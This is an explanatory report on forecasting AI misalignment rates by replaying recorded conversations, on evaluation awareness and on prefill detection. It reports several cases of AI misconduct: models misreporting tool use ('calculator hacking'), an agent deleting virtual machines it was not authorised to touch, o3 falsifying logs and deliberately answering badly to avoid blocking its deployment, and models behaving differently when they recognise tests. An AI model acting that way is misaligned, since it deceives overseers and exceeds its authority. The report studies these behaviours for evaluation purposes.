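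The simulation also passed a test of whether it could find a new kind of misalignment. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues report that their automated auditor would have found this before release if they had run it at the time. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT that they knew of from these releases. They call the evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. The example illustrates an advantage of generating new replies, since the new model can show a habit that never appeared in the old model's conversations.

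### Little gain over last month's rate

The simulation did less well against the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A one-sided test gave no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66).

The test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of flagged replies. If the forecast rate is p and K of N replies are flagged, the score is

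−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Errors in common categories have more effect on this score than equally large relative errors in rare ones. A large success on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled out a large failure on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what was left. The test therefore had little chance of detecting a modest advantage, and its result doesn't show that the simulation is useless.

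The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

They also report that the simulation beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But looking only at those categories favors the simulation, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in each of them. The previous rate has the advantage in the other nine, which changed less, and the simulation beat it in only three of those. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, so the comparison across all 20 is fairer. OpenAI's public summary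 gives only the results for large changes.

Two other figures are weaker evidence for the forecasts than they seem. Across three releases, the correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of this arises because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures show that the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while GPT-5.2's rates have one of about 0.87. OpenAI also reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all releases. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 gives almost the same median error.

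The forecasts are more useful when a developer compares one simulation with another. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for the new model, which predicted almost no change, and the real rate rose by only 13%. Comparing the forecast of 36.5 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have suggested a large fall. An error that affects both simulations equally cancels out when they are compared, which is why OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6.

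### Forecasts and corrections

The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, meaning they publicly filed their forecasts and planned tests in advance. They filed the first version on March 6, before the model's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the two weeks they had chosen for measuring the outcomes had ended. Williams and colleagues state that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. If so, the outcomes can't have influenced the forecasts, even though the final ones were made after the release.

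After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was in the code that turned the difficult-prompt scores into rates, and fixing it made that method more accurate. The other was a copying error, in which they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the correct rate, a prediction of no change was too low by a factor of 1.2 rather than 4.4.

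| Stage | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, before release | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| New forecasts, after release but before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Same forecasts with the mistakes corrected | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

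The p-values come from the average scores, not from the number of categories won. Both corrections made the method look worse, and the researchers published them, which is a reason to trust their account. They also warn against treating the last p-value of 0.047 as confirming their hypothesis, because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the corrections. The only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

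### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

- **Environment mismatch** is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations and its real rate. The model and the conversations are the same, so only the setting can differ.
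- **Prefix mismatch** is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations and its simulated rate on its own. The model and the setting are the same, so only the conversations differ.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was the simulation's software, which generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since changed it. This explanation would fit the failure on calculator hacking, which involves a working browser tool.

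Engineers can probably fix such differences more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. But the two errors can cancel out. If a faulty simulation halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will match the true rate, and fixing only the simulation will make the forecast less accurate.

A developer can run part of this check before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before it released GPT-5.6, and the simulated rates still differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but several were too large.

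The prefix mismatch was small for these releases, partly because they were similar products that came out a few months apart. It would probably be larger for a model with new abilities. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions, but it still suggests that developers should use their most recent conversations.

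### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is much harder to copy for coding agents, which may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. In OpenAI's test with its employees' runs, a language model made up the results of these actions. To make them more realistic, Williams and colleagues gave this simulator four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result when the new agent took the same action;
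- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a database of real tool results from other runs;
- read-only access to network services.

They then gave GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra help, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

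This is a good result, but it depends on the judge. In the July system card, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as both the new agent and the judge, and the judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. The card doesn't establish whether the newer model was a better judge or a harder agent to simulate. An ending that looks realistic can still lead the agent to behave differently. The simulator can copy the original results only while the new agent does roughly what the old one did, so it has the least information when the new agent does something unusual.

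A more direct check is to compare simulated rates of misbehaviour with real ones. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs, the two rates were close. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When OpenAI monitored employees' actual use, it found increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. Some of the starting points came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped the forecast.

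### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. People agreed to share these conversations in exchange for free access to the models. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

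*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports better forecasts than one might expect from WildChat conversations that are two or three years old. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, yet GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to work with tools, such as lying about tool results, as in the other categories. Few people used chatbots for such work when WildChat was collected. The collection has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it.

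Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the loss from not seeing the reasoning was greatest for replies that hide the model's uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models that had also been through a Petri audit, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97), even though Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented situations and WildChat mostly contains everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday behaviour may predict serious misconduct, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect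 everyday faults. The rankings would also be similar if newer models simply do better on both tests. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

No outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts. Anyone can compare the registered forecasts with the rates OpenAI published, but only OpenAI can recount the real replies. It developed the method, wrote the grading prompts, measured the outcomes and sells the models. An independent evaluator with access to the private conversations could repeat the count with a different grader.

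Later forecasts have also been hard to check. OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation too much, it said, to compare them fairly with the real rates. The April estimates included an increase in fabricated facts. OpenAI thought this might be a false alarm caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations, and said it would investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its test should assume the worst until it has done so. He also noted that GPT-5.5 seemed about as well behaved overall as GPT-5.4 when he compared the simulated results for both models.

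## Where a fixed history departs from live interaction

OpenAI's forecasts concern a single reply at the end of a conversation that a user had with an earlier model. In a whole conversation, each reply affects what comes next. Suppose a patient tells the clinic's new chatbot that she is 12 weeks pregnant, and it takes her to mean that she gave birth 12 weeks ago. In a live conversation, that mistake could spoil all its later advice unless she corrects it. In a replay, her next message is the one she sent after the old chatbot understood her correctly. The replay counts the new chatbot's mistake once and then leaves it out of the history, so the mistake doesn't affect later replies and nobody has to correct it.

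Researchers call such a history off-policy because the tested model didn't produce the earlier replies. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. In an on-policy history, the tested model produced the earlier replies during the same run.

### How a 1% error rate can become 22%

In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as steering by copying an expert. The usual test measures how often the program departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert encountered. Call this error rate ε, and suppose the task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that once the program acts for itself, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by on the order of T²ε, rather than the Tε one might expect. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,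 a mistake can lead to situations the expert never encountered, and the test provides no information about what the program does there.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation for a program that never recovers. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it is lost from then on, it has T − t + 1 bad steps. Adding up the possibilities gives the expected number of bad steps:

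Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1) = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε

If a model has a 1% error rate per step and every step after its first error is also bad, a 50-step live run averages 10.9 bad steps, or 22% of the total. Replay restores the correct history after every step, so it shows an average of only 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 bad steps. The formula T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate, gives 25, which is an upper limit rather than a prediction.

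About 60% of runs (0.99^50) contain no mistake, whether they are replayed or live. A live run that goes wrong has about 28 bad steps on average, while a replayed one has just over one. So replay can be a good way to estimate how often a model would complete a task without a mistake, at least if each step has only one right answer, but it provides no information about what happens after the first mistake.

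Most real systems have some chance of recovering. Suppose that after each bad step, the program has a fixed chance of being back on track at the next one:

| Expected bad steps | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.5 | 2 |
| Live, no recovery | 10.9 | 114 |
| Live, 10% chance of recovery at each step | 3.8 | 17 |
| Live, 50% chance of recovery at each step | 1.0 | 3.9 |

Even a modest ability to recover makes a large difference, especially in long tasks. Ross and colleagues prove a general version of this, measuring ε in the situations the program itself gets into. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert then takes over, the program's extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert could get back on track within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, but if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T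 and the limit is T²ε again.

### Driving on a recorded road

Researchers have compared open-loop and closed-loop tests most directly for self-driving cars. In an open-loop test, a recorded drive plays the same way regardless of what the system decides, and the score depends on how closely its decisions match the original driver's. In a closed-loop test, the system controls a car in a simulator and has to respond to the results of its own decisions.

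Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images. They measured each model's average squared steering error on recorded drives, then had it drive through a simulated town it hadn't seen in training. Among the half of the models that did best on the recordings, the correlation between this error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Excluding the other half tends to weaken a correlation, but a developer would be choosing among the better models anyway.

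Of two models with similar errors on the recordings, one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single badly timed turn can cause a crash but has little effect on the average error over thousands of images.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from two extra cameras, angled to the left and right. These images resemble what a car would see after drifting off course, so they help test whether a model can recover. An evaluator of chatbots could similarly include prefixes in which the assistant has already made a mistake.

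Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of test could even rank systems in opposite orders. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds. Its closed-loop scores depend on things like collisions, progress and comfort. All of them run from 0 to 100:

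| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars follow the recording | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (simple rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (improved rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (improved rules plus a learned long-range path) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

In one scenario, IDM picked a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, but it scored badly in the open-loop test because it didn't match the human. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but when it controlled the car, its small errors accumulated until it left the road, a fault the open-loop test did not detect.

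PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's plan and changes only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator doesn't use to control the car. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 and left the driving scores unchanged.

Recorded drives can also reveal part of the answer to the system being tested. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a planner that received no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a driving command. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, its predicted positions were off by an average of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for two leading systems with cameras. One reason is that 73.9% of the recordings show the car going straight. The car's current motion also reflects decisions the human driver has already made, so a planner can do well by assuming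 that the driver will keep doing the same thing. But the planner without cameras did worse on a new measure, with 2.9% of its paths crossing the edge of the road, against 2.5% and 1.6% for the other two. The researchers didn't let any of these planners drive, so the study shows how weak the test was, but not how well the planners would have driven on a road.

The closed-loop tests that Codevilla and Dauner used were also simulations, so the exact correlations may not hold for real cars. Driving researchers have not settled the question. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that earlier comparisons rarely went beyond simple settings, and proposes a new measure for recorded data.

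### Conversations that someone else kept on track

OpenAI's replay doesn't penalise harmless differences, because its graders check only for misbehaviour. But the new model still benefits from earlier replies that may be better than its own.

A fixed history may raise a model's score by supplying correct earlier turns that the model might not have produced itself. This may have happened in *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models make the right function calls, which are requests to other software, such as looking up an employee's remaining holiday. The test uses 109 conversations written by people, and at every turn the model receives the correct history, even if it made a mistake at the turn before. Most models' scores fell or stayed about the same as conversations got longer, but Llama 3.1 405B's appeared to rise. Alkhouli and colleagues suggest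 that the correct earlier turns served as worked examples. They didn't test this, and only 25 items came from the longest conversations. A direct test would ask the same later questions with the model's own earlier replies in the history.

When a request needs several calls in a row, Alkhouli and colleagues measure the model's accuracy on each call after correct earlier calls, then multiply the accuracies. This reasonably estimates how often a model would get every call right, for the same reason that replay gives the right share of flawless runs. It can't show whether the model would notice a failed call and try again.

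Models can have trouble recovering from their own early replies. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues took complete instructions for six kinds of task and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. Performance was 39% lower on average than when models received everything in one message. The models often guessed at missing details early on and then relied on those guesses. A test that supplied a correct history at every turn would have removed the guesses and hidden the problem. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the size of the drop may have changed.

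Even the reply to a first message may depend on history, because some chatbots store information about their users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers compared the replies with those from the same models without user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one medical question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the replies from users' accounts included all four possible answers.

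These results are good evidence that tests without a history can make a model look more uniform than it is in use. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because Wang and colleagues used only four benchmark questions and chose ones whose answers already varied. A chatbot app may also give the model other instructions or tools, so personal history may not explain the whole difference.

### When one replayed turn is enough

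Some evidence suggests that these effects are often small. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns. Small effects are plausible for forecasts about single replies when the histories come from a similar, recent model. Many chats, including most in the WildChat sample, are also too short for errors to accumulate much.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared a model's replayed turns with its original behaviour in a puzzle task. A person describes a piece, and an AI model has to pick it from 24 similar ones and place it. When the researchers replayed single turns with GPT-4.1, it made the same decision about whether to act in 95% of cases and chose the same piece in 86%.

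This is encouraging for claims about single turns. But each puzzle needs four pieces, and if agreement on each piece were independent of the others, all four choices would match only 55% of the time (0.86^4). Poelitz and colleagues also acknowledge that their replays can't show how a different action or a question would have changed the rest of the conversation. This limit matters more for models that ask more questions. With the puzzle shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%, and the recording might not contain the answers.

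A formula can limit how far a replayed rate is from the live one. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, compares grading a fixed set of stored replies with grading what a model writes itself. He proves that the difference in average harm is at most a constant times the total variation distance between the two sources of replies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. The same reasoning works for histories. Let f(h) be the probability that the model's next reply is bad after history h, P the distribution of histories the model would meet live, and Q the distribution of recorded ones. Then

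|average of f under P − average of f under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance. If users' first messages come from the same source and nothing else is stored about them, the distance is zero and replaying the first reply gives the right rate. If the distance is 0.1 by the fifth turn, the replayed rate for that turn could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a failure rate of 40%, but it is useless for one of 1 in 1,000.

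These results suggest that replaying one turn is enough when the claim is about the reply itself and the new model would probably have reached a similar point in the conversation on its own. For example, a clinic could use replay to find out how often a chatbot recommends an unsafe painkiller in its first answer. The results also suggest that an evaluator needs live runs when the claim is about how a conversation or task ends, when the model's choices change what it sees next, or when its ability to recover matters. All three conditions usually hold for coding agents, since one deleted file can affect every later step.

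The evaluator can check doubtful cases by sampling the new model's mistakes and letting the model continue for ten more turns after each one. If each mistake leads to 0.2 further bad turns on average, the total is about 1.2 times the replay count, and replay is probably good enough. If each leads to eight, the total is about nine times the replay count. The sample should also include conversations that began with the new model, since two good models can take a conversation in different directions without either making a mistake.

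### Who plays the user

Live runs need a user to reply to the model. Real people are slow and expensive, and asking them to test dangerous behaviour may be unethical. A fixed script is cheap, but Alkhouli and colleagues point out that it is written for one expected path through the conversation, so a model that takes another path is penalised. The usual alternative is a simulated user, normally another language model told whom to imitate and what to ask for.

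Simulating the user adds simulator error, meaning that the result differs from real use because the simulated user behaves differently from a real one. For example, in nuPlan, the human's recorded drive scores 94 when the other cars follow their recorded paths and 80 when a program controls them. The drive is identical in both cases, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from how the other cars behave.

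A simulator can also favour one system over another. nuPlan's reactive cars use rules similar to IDM's, and its developers warn in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that this may give IDM an unfair advantage. The comparison by Dauner and colleagues shows little sign of one, since IDM scored 77 with these cars and 76 with cars that followed the recording. The same concern applies when a language model plays the user for a closely related model, since the two may share habits and misunderstandings that real users don't have.

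Wang and colleagues compared simulated users with their 800 real ones. Adding WildChat conversations to the prompt produced less variety in recommendations than real accounts did, while adding a short description of an invented user tended to produce more. On the medical question that produced all four answers across real accounts, the invented users produced a similar range of answers but the right one more often. The researchers recommend simulated users as an improvement on tests with no history, and suggest adjusting the simulations with data from real users.

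Developers who have records of real conversations with an old model can run the simulated user with that model first and compare the simulated conversations with the real ones. The comparison should cover how often users correct mistakes, give up or change their minds, as well as how natural their messages look. But a simulated user that is realistic with the old model may still be unrealistic with a new one, particularly if the new model behaves in ways users haven't seen before.

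How often users catch mistakes affects how long errors last. In another part of the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues showed people recorded turns with the AI's usual messages and asked what they would do next. They accepted 78% of the wrong placements. This fell to 57% when the AI's message described the chosen piece precisely, and to 36% when the researchers also added doubt to the messages for wrong choices. Real users' next turns therefore depend heavily on how the model words its reply.

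Suppose users catch 22% of bad steps in the 50-step example, and the model recovers only when they do. A live run would then average about 2 bad steps. With a simulated user that catches every mistake immediately, the average would be 0.5, the same as in replay.

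## Whether the model recognises the test or the history

If a simulated patient writes unlike any real one, the clinic's chatbot might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which would spoil the test. In 2015, regulators found that some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

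The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires cars to meet emissions limits in a laboratory test, run on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 with software that recognised this test. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car on rollers speeds up and slows down for many minutes without anybody steering, which rarely happens on a road.

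Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test. In normal driving the controls were much less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the allegations covered about 482,000 cars.

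Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, because the cars passed it. Researchers from West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation instead fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. They expected fairly clean diesels but measured emissions of up to 35 times the limit, and further work uncovered the software. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

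Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and made the car run differently during them. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training data may include descriptions of tests and its training may reward whatever the graders like.

### Being able to tell, and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to reason, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and six groups of ordinary tests. They used separate copies of GPT-5.2 as judges. One classified each conversation as real use or a test. Another searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A third searched for any reasoning about oversight,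 such as how someone might grade or monitor the answer.

| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
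| Four groups of capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The classifier relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Replayed conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did, which is a clear advantage of replay. But the replayed conversations in this comparison contained GPT-5.2's own earlier replies. When OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour, the conversations contain its predecessor's replies, and this comparison doesn't show whether the new model would recognise that they aren't its own.

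The table also shows that a model that can recognise a test does not always think about being tested. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the classifier recognised 99.9% of the runs, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in only 1.5% of them. The 26.8% for scheming tests is an average over fifteen tests with very different rates. One, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied some 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%. Eight of the others had a rate of zero.

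Recognition distorts a score only if it changes behaviour. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, b₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test and b₀ its rate when it doesn't. The test then gives a rate of

r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₀

Suppose a model recognises 99% of test cases as tests. It misbehaves in 1% of the cases it believes are tests and 10% of the cases it believes are real. The test will then show a misbehaviour rate of about 1.1%. If the model also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in real use is about 9.6%. But if the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it believes it is being tested, the test gives the right rate even when the model recognises every test. Evidence that a model recognises nearly every test is therefore a reason to check its score, but isn't enough to show that the score is wrong.

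### Whether recognition changes behaviour

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines reasoning about oversight, which it calls metagaming, after tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game. A model can metagame without believing that it is in a test, for example by following an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation. In OpenAI's 2025 model o3, such reasoning became more common during training meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

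In two tests, misbehaviour changed in the same direction as reasoning about oversight. One test gives the model a reason to falsify logs. Between the end of that stage of training and release, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the other test, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour, such as deliberately answering badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the improvement on the first test came from better motives or whether the model had only stopped writing such reasoning down.

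In the GPT-5.2 comparison, monitors also rated from 0 to 100 how much reasoning about oversight affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 for scheming tests, 72.7 for reward-hacking tests and 0.08 for real conversations. The ratings are based on written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused a decision.

Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test are better evidence, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls their results mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted text into the reasoning of open models and found that stated awareness of a test had little effect on behaviour, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on the FORTRESS benchmark. It also describes a study in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer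 without ever mentioning a test, so searching their reasoning would have missed the effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed how often models complied with harmful requests by altering their internal representations of being in a test.

Recognition could also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some models misbehave in safety tests because they are giving researchers the striking results they seem to want. When instructions told models that they were talking to real users, the models still classified 15% to 55% of the conversations as evaluations. Prompts in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage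 points. These classifications were correct, but they show that telling a model it is talking to real users doesn't reliably convince it.

The evidence about motive is weaker. Baek and colleagues argue that a model hiding bad goals should behave well whenever it suspects a test. They acknowledge that a sophisticated model might still misbehave if it thought the signs of a test were unreliable. Since the bias could go either way, an evaluator can't correct a score by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

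### Noticing text that someone else wrote

A model might also notice that it didn't write its side of a conversation. Evaluators often use prefills, text placed in the assistant's turns as if the model had written it. Replaying a recorded conversation with a new model also gives that model turns it didn't write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect such text.

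Harmful prefills would make poor test items, because a model that refuses to continue one may be objecting to the harm without noticing that someone else wrote it. The researchers therefore used trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They had GPT-5 write the questions, removed duplicates and put each of the remaining 1,527 to a model in seven wordings. They kept only the questions on which the model made the same choice every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for the option the model hadn't chosen:

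| Kind of inserted text | What the model receives | Opus 4.5 detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The start of a train of thought, cut off mid-sentence | 34% |
| Direct answer | The first 25 or so words of a reply, cut off mid-sentence | 35% |
| Earlier turn | A complete reply, after which the user asks for a final answer | 9% |

A model counted as detecting inserted text if it answered "not me" when the researchers later asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Opus 4.5 never gave this answer about replies it had produced in the conversation, so its false positive rate was 0%. These figures are for inserted text that Opus 4.5 had written in a separate session, where it was told to argue for the other option. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the inserted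 text.

The researchers also measured resistance, meaning how often the model's final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. Opus 4.5 resisted 49% of the inserted reasoning, and in about half of those cases it claimed all the text as its own. With direct answers, it detected the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08).

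Detection and resistance also have different causes. When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose nearly fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose 32-fold, while the odds of detection rose less than twofold. A model that drops an inserted position may be returning to what it would have said anyway.

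The 9% to 35% range is a low estimate of what Opus 4.5 can do. When the researchers let it reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on inserted and genuine text, so guessing gives 50%. Detection fell when the researchers' question didn't mention inserted text as a possibility, so a detection rate depends on the question as well as the model.

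### Starting a model in the middle of misconduct

Prefills are most useful for situations that a model would rarely or never reach on its own. A misalignment-continuation test gives a model a history in which it appears to have been misbehaving, and measures whether it carries on. Wang and colleagues used 500 invented transcripts of agents doing things like sabotaging research or copying a model's weights out of a company. One language model wrote the transcripts, and another checked them and had any that looked unrealistic revised. The researchers cut each transcript shortly before a late act of misconduct and had the tested model write the next message.

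GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, and Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, did so in about 58%. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misconduct in about 48% of cases, but most models did so in fewer than 10%.

These tests can show whether a model would correct itself after a lapse, but not how often it would lapse. If a model begins such misconduct in one task in 100,000 and continues it 6% of the time, the test estimates only the 6%, while the model would both begin and continue the misconduct in about one task in 1.7 million.

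Even that estimate may not apply to real lapses. If a model had actually started copying weights, something would have caused it to, perhaps a flaw in its training or an odd instruction, and the same cause might lead it to continue. The inserted history contains the earlier actions but may leave out whatever would have caused them, so a model that would never have started copying might stop immediately even if one that really had started might continue.

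The model may also recognise that it didn't write the history. After Opus 4.5 replied, the researchers asked whether the earlier messages were its own, and it answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. If this recognition influenced its replies, the test would show only that Opus 4.5 doesn't continue someone else's misconduct.

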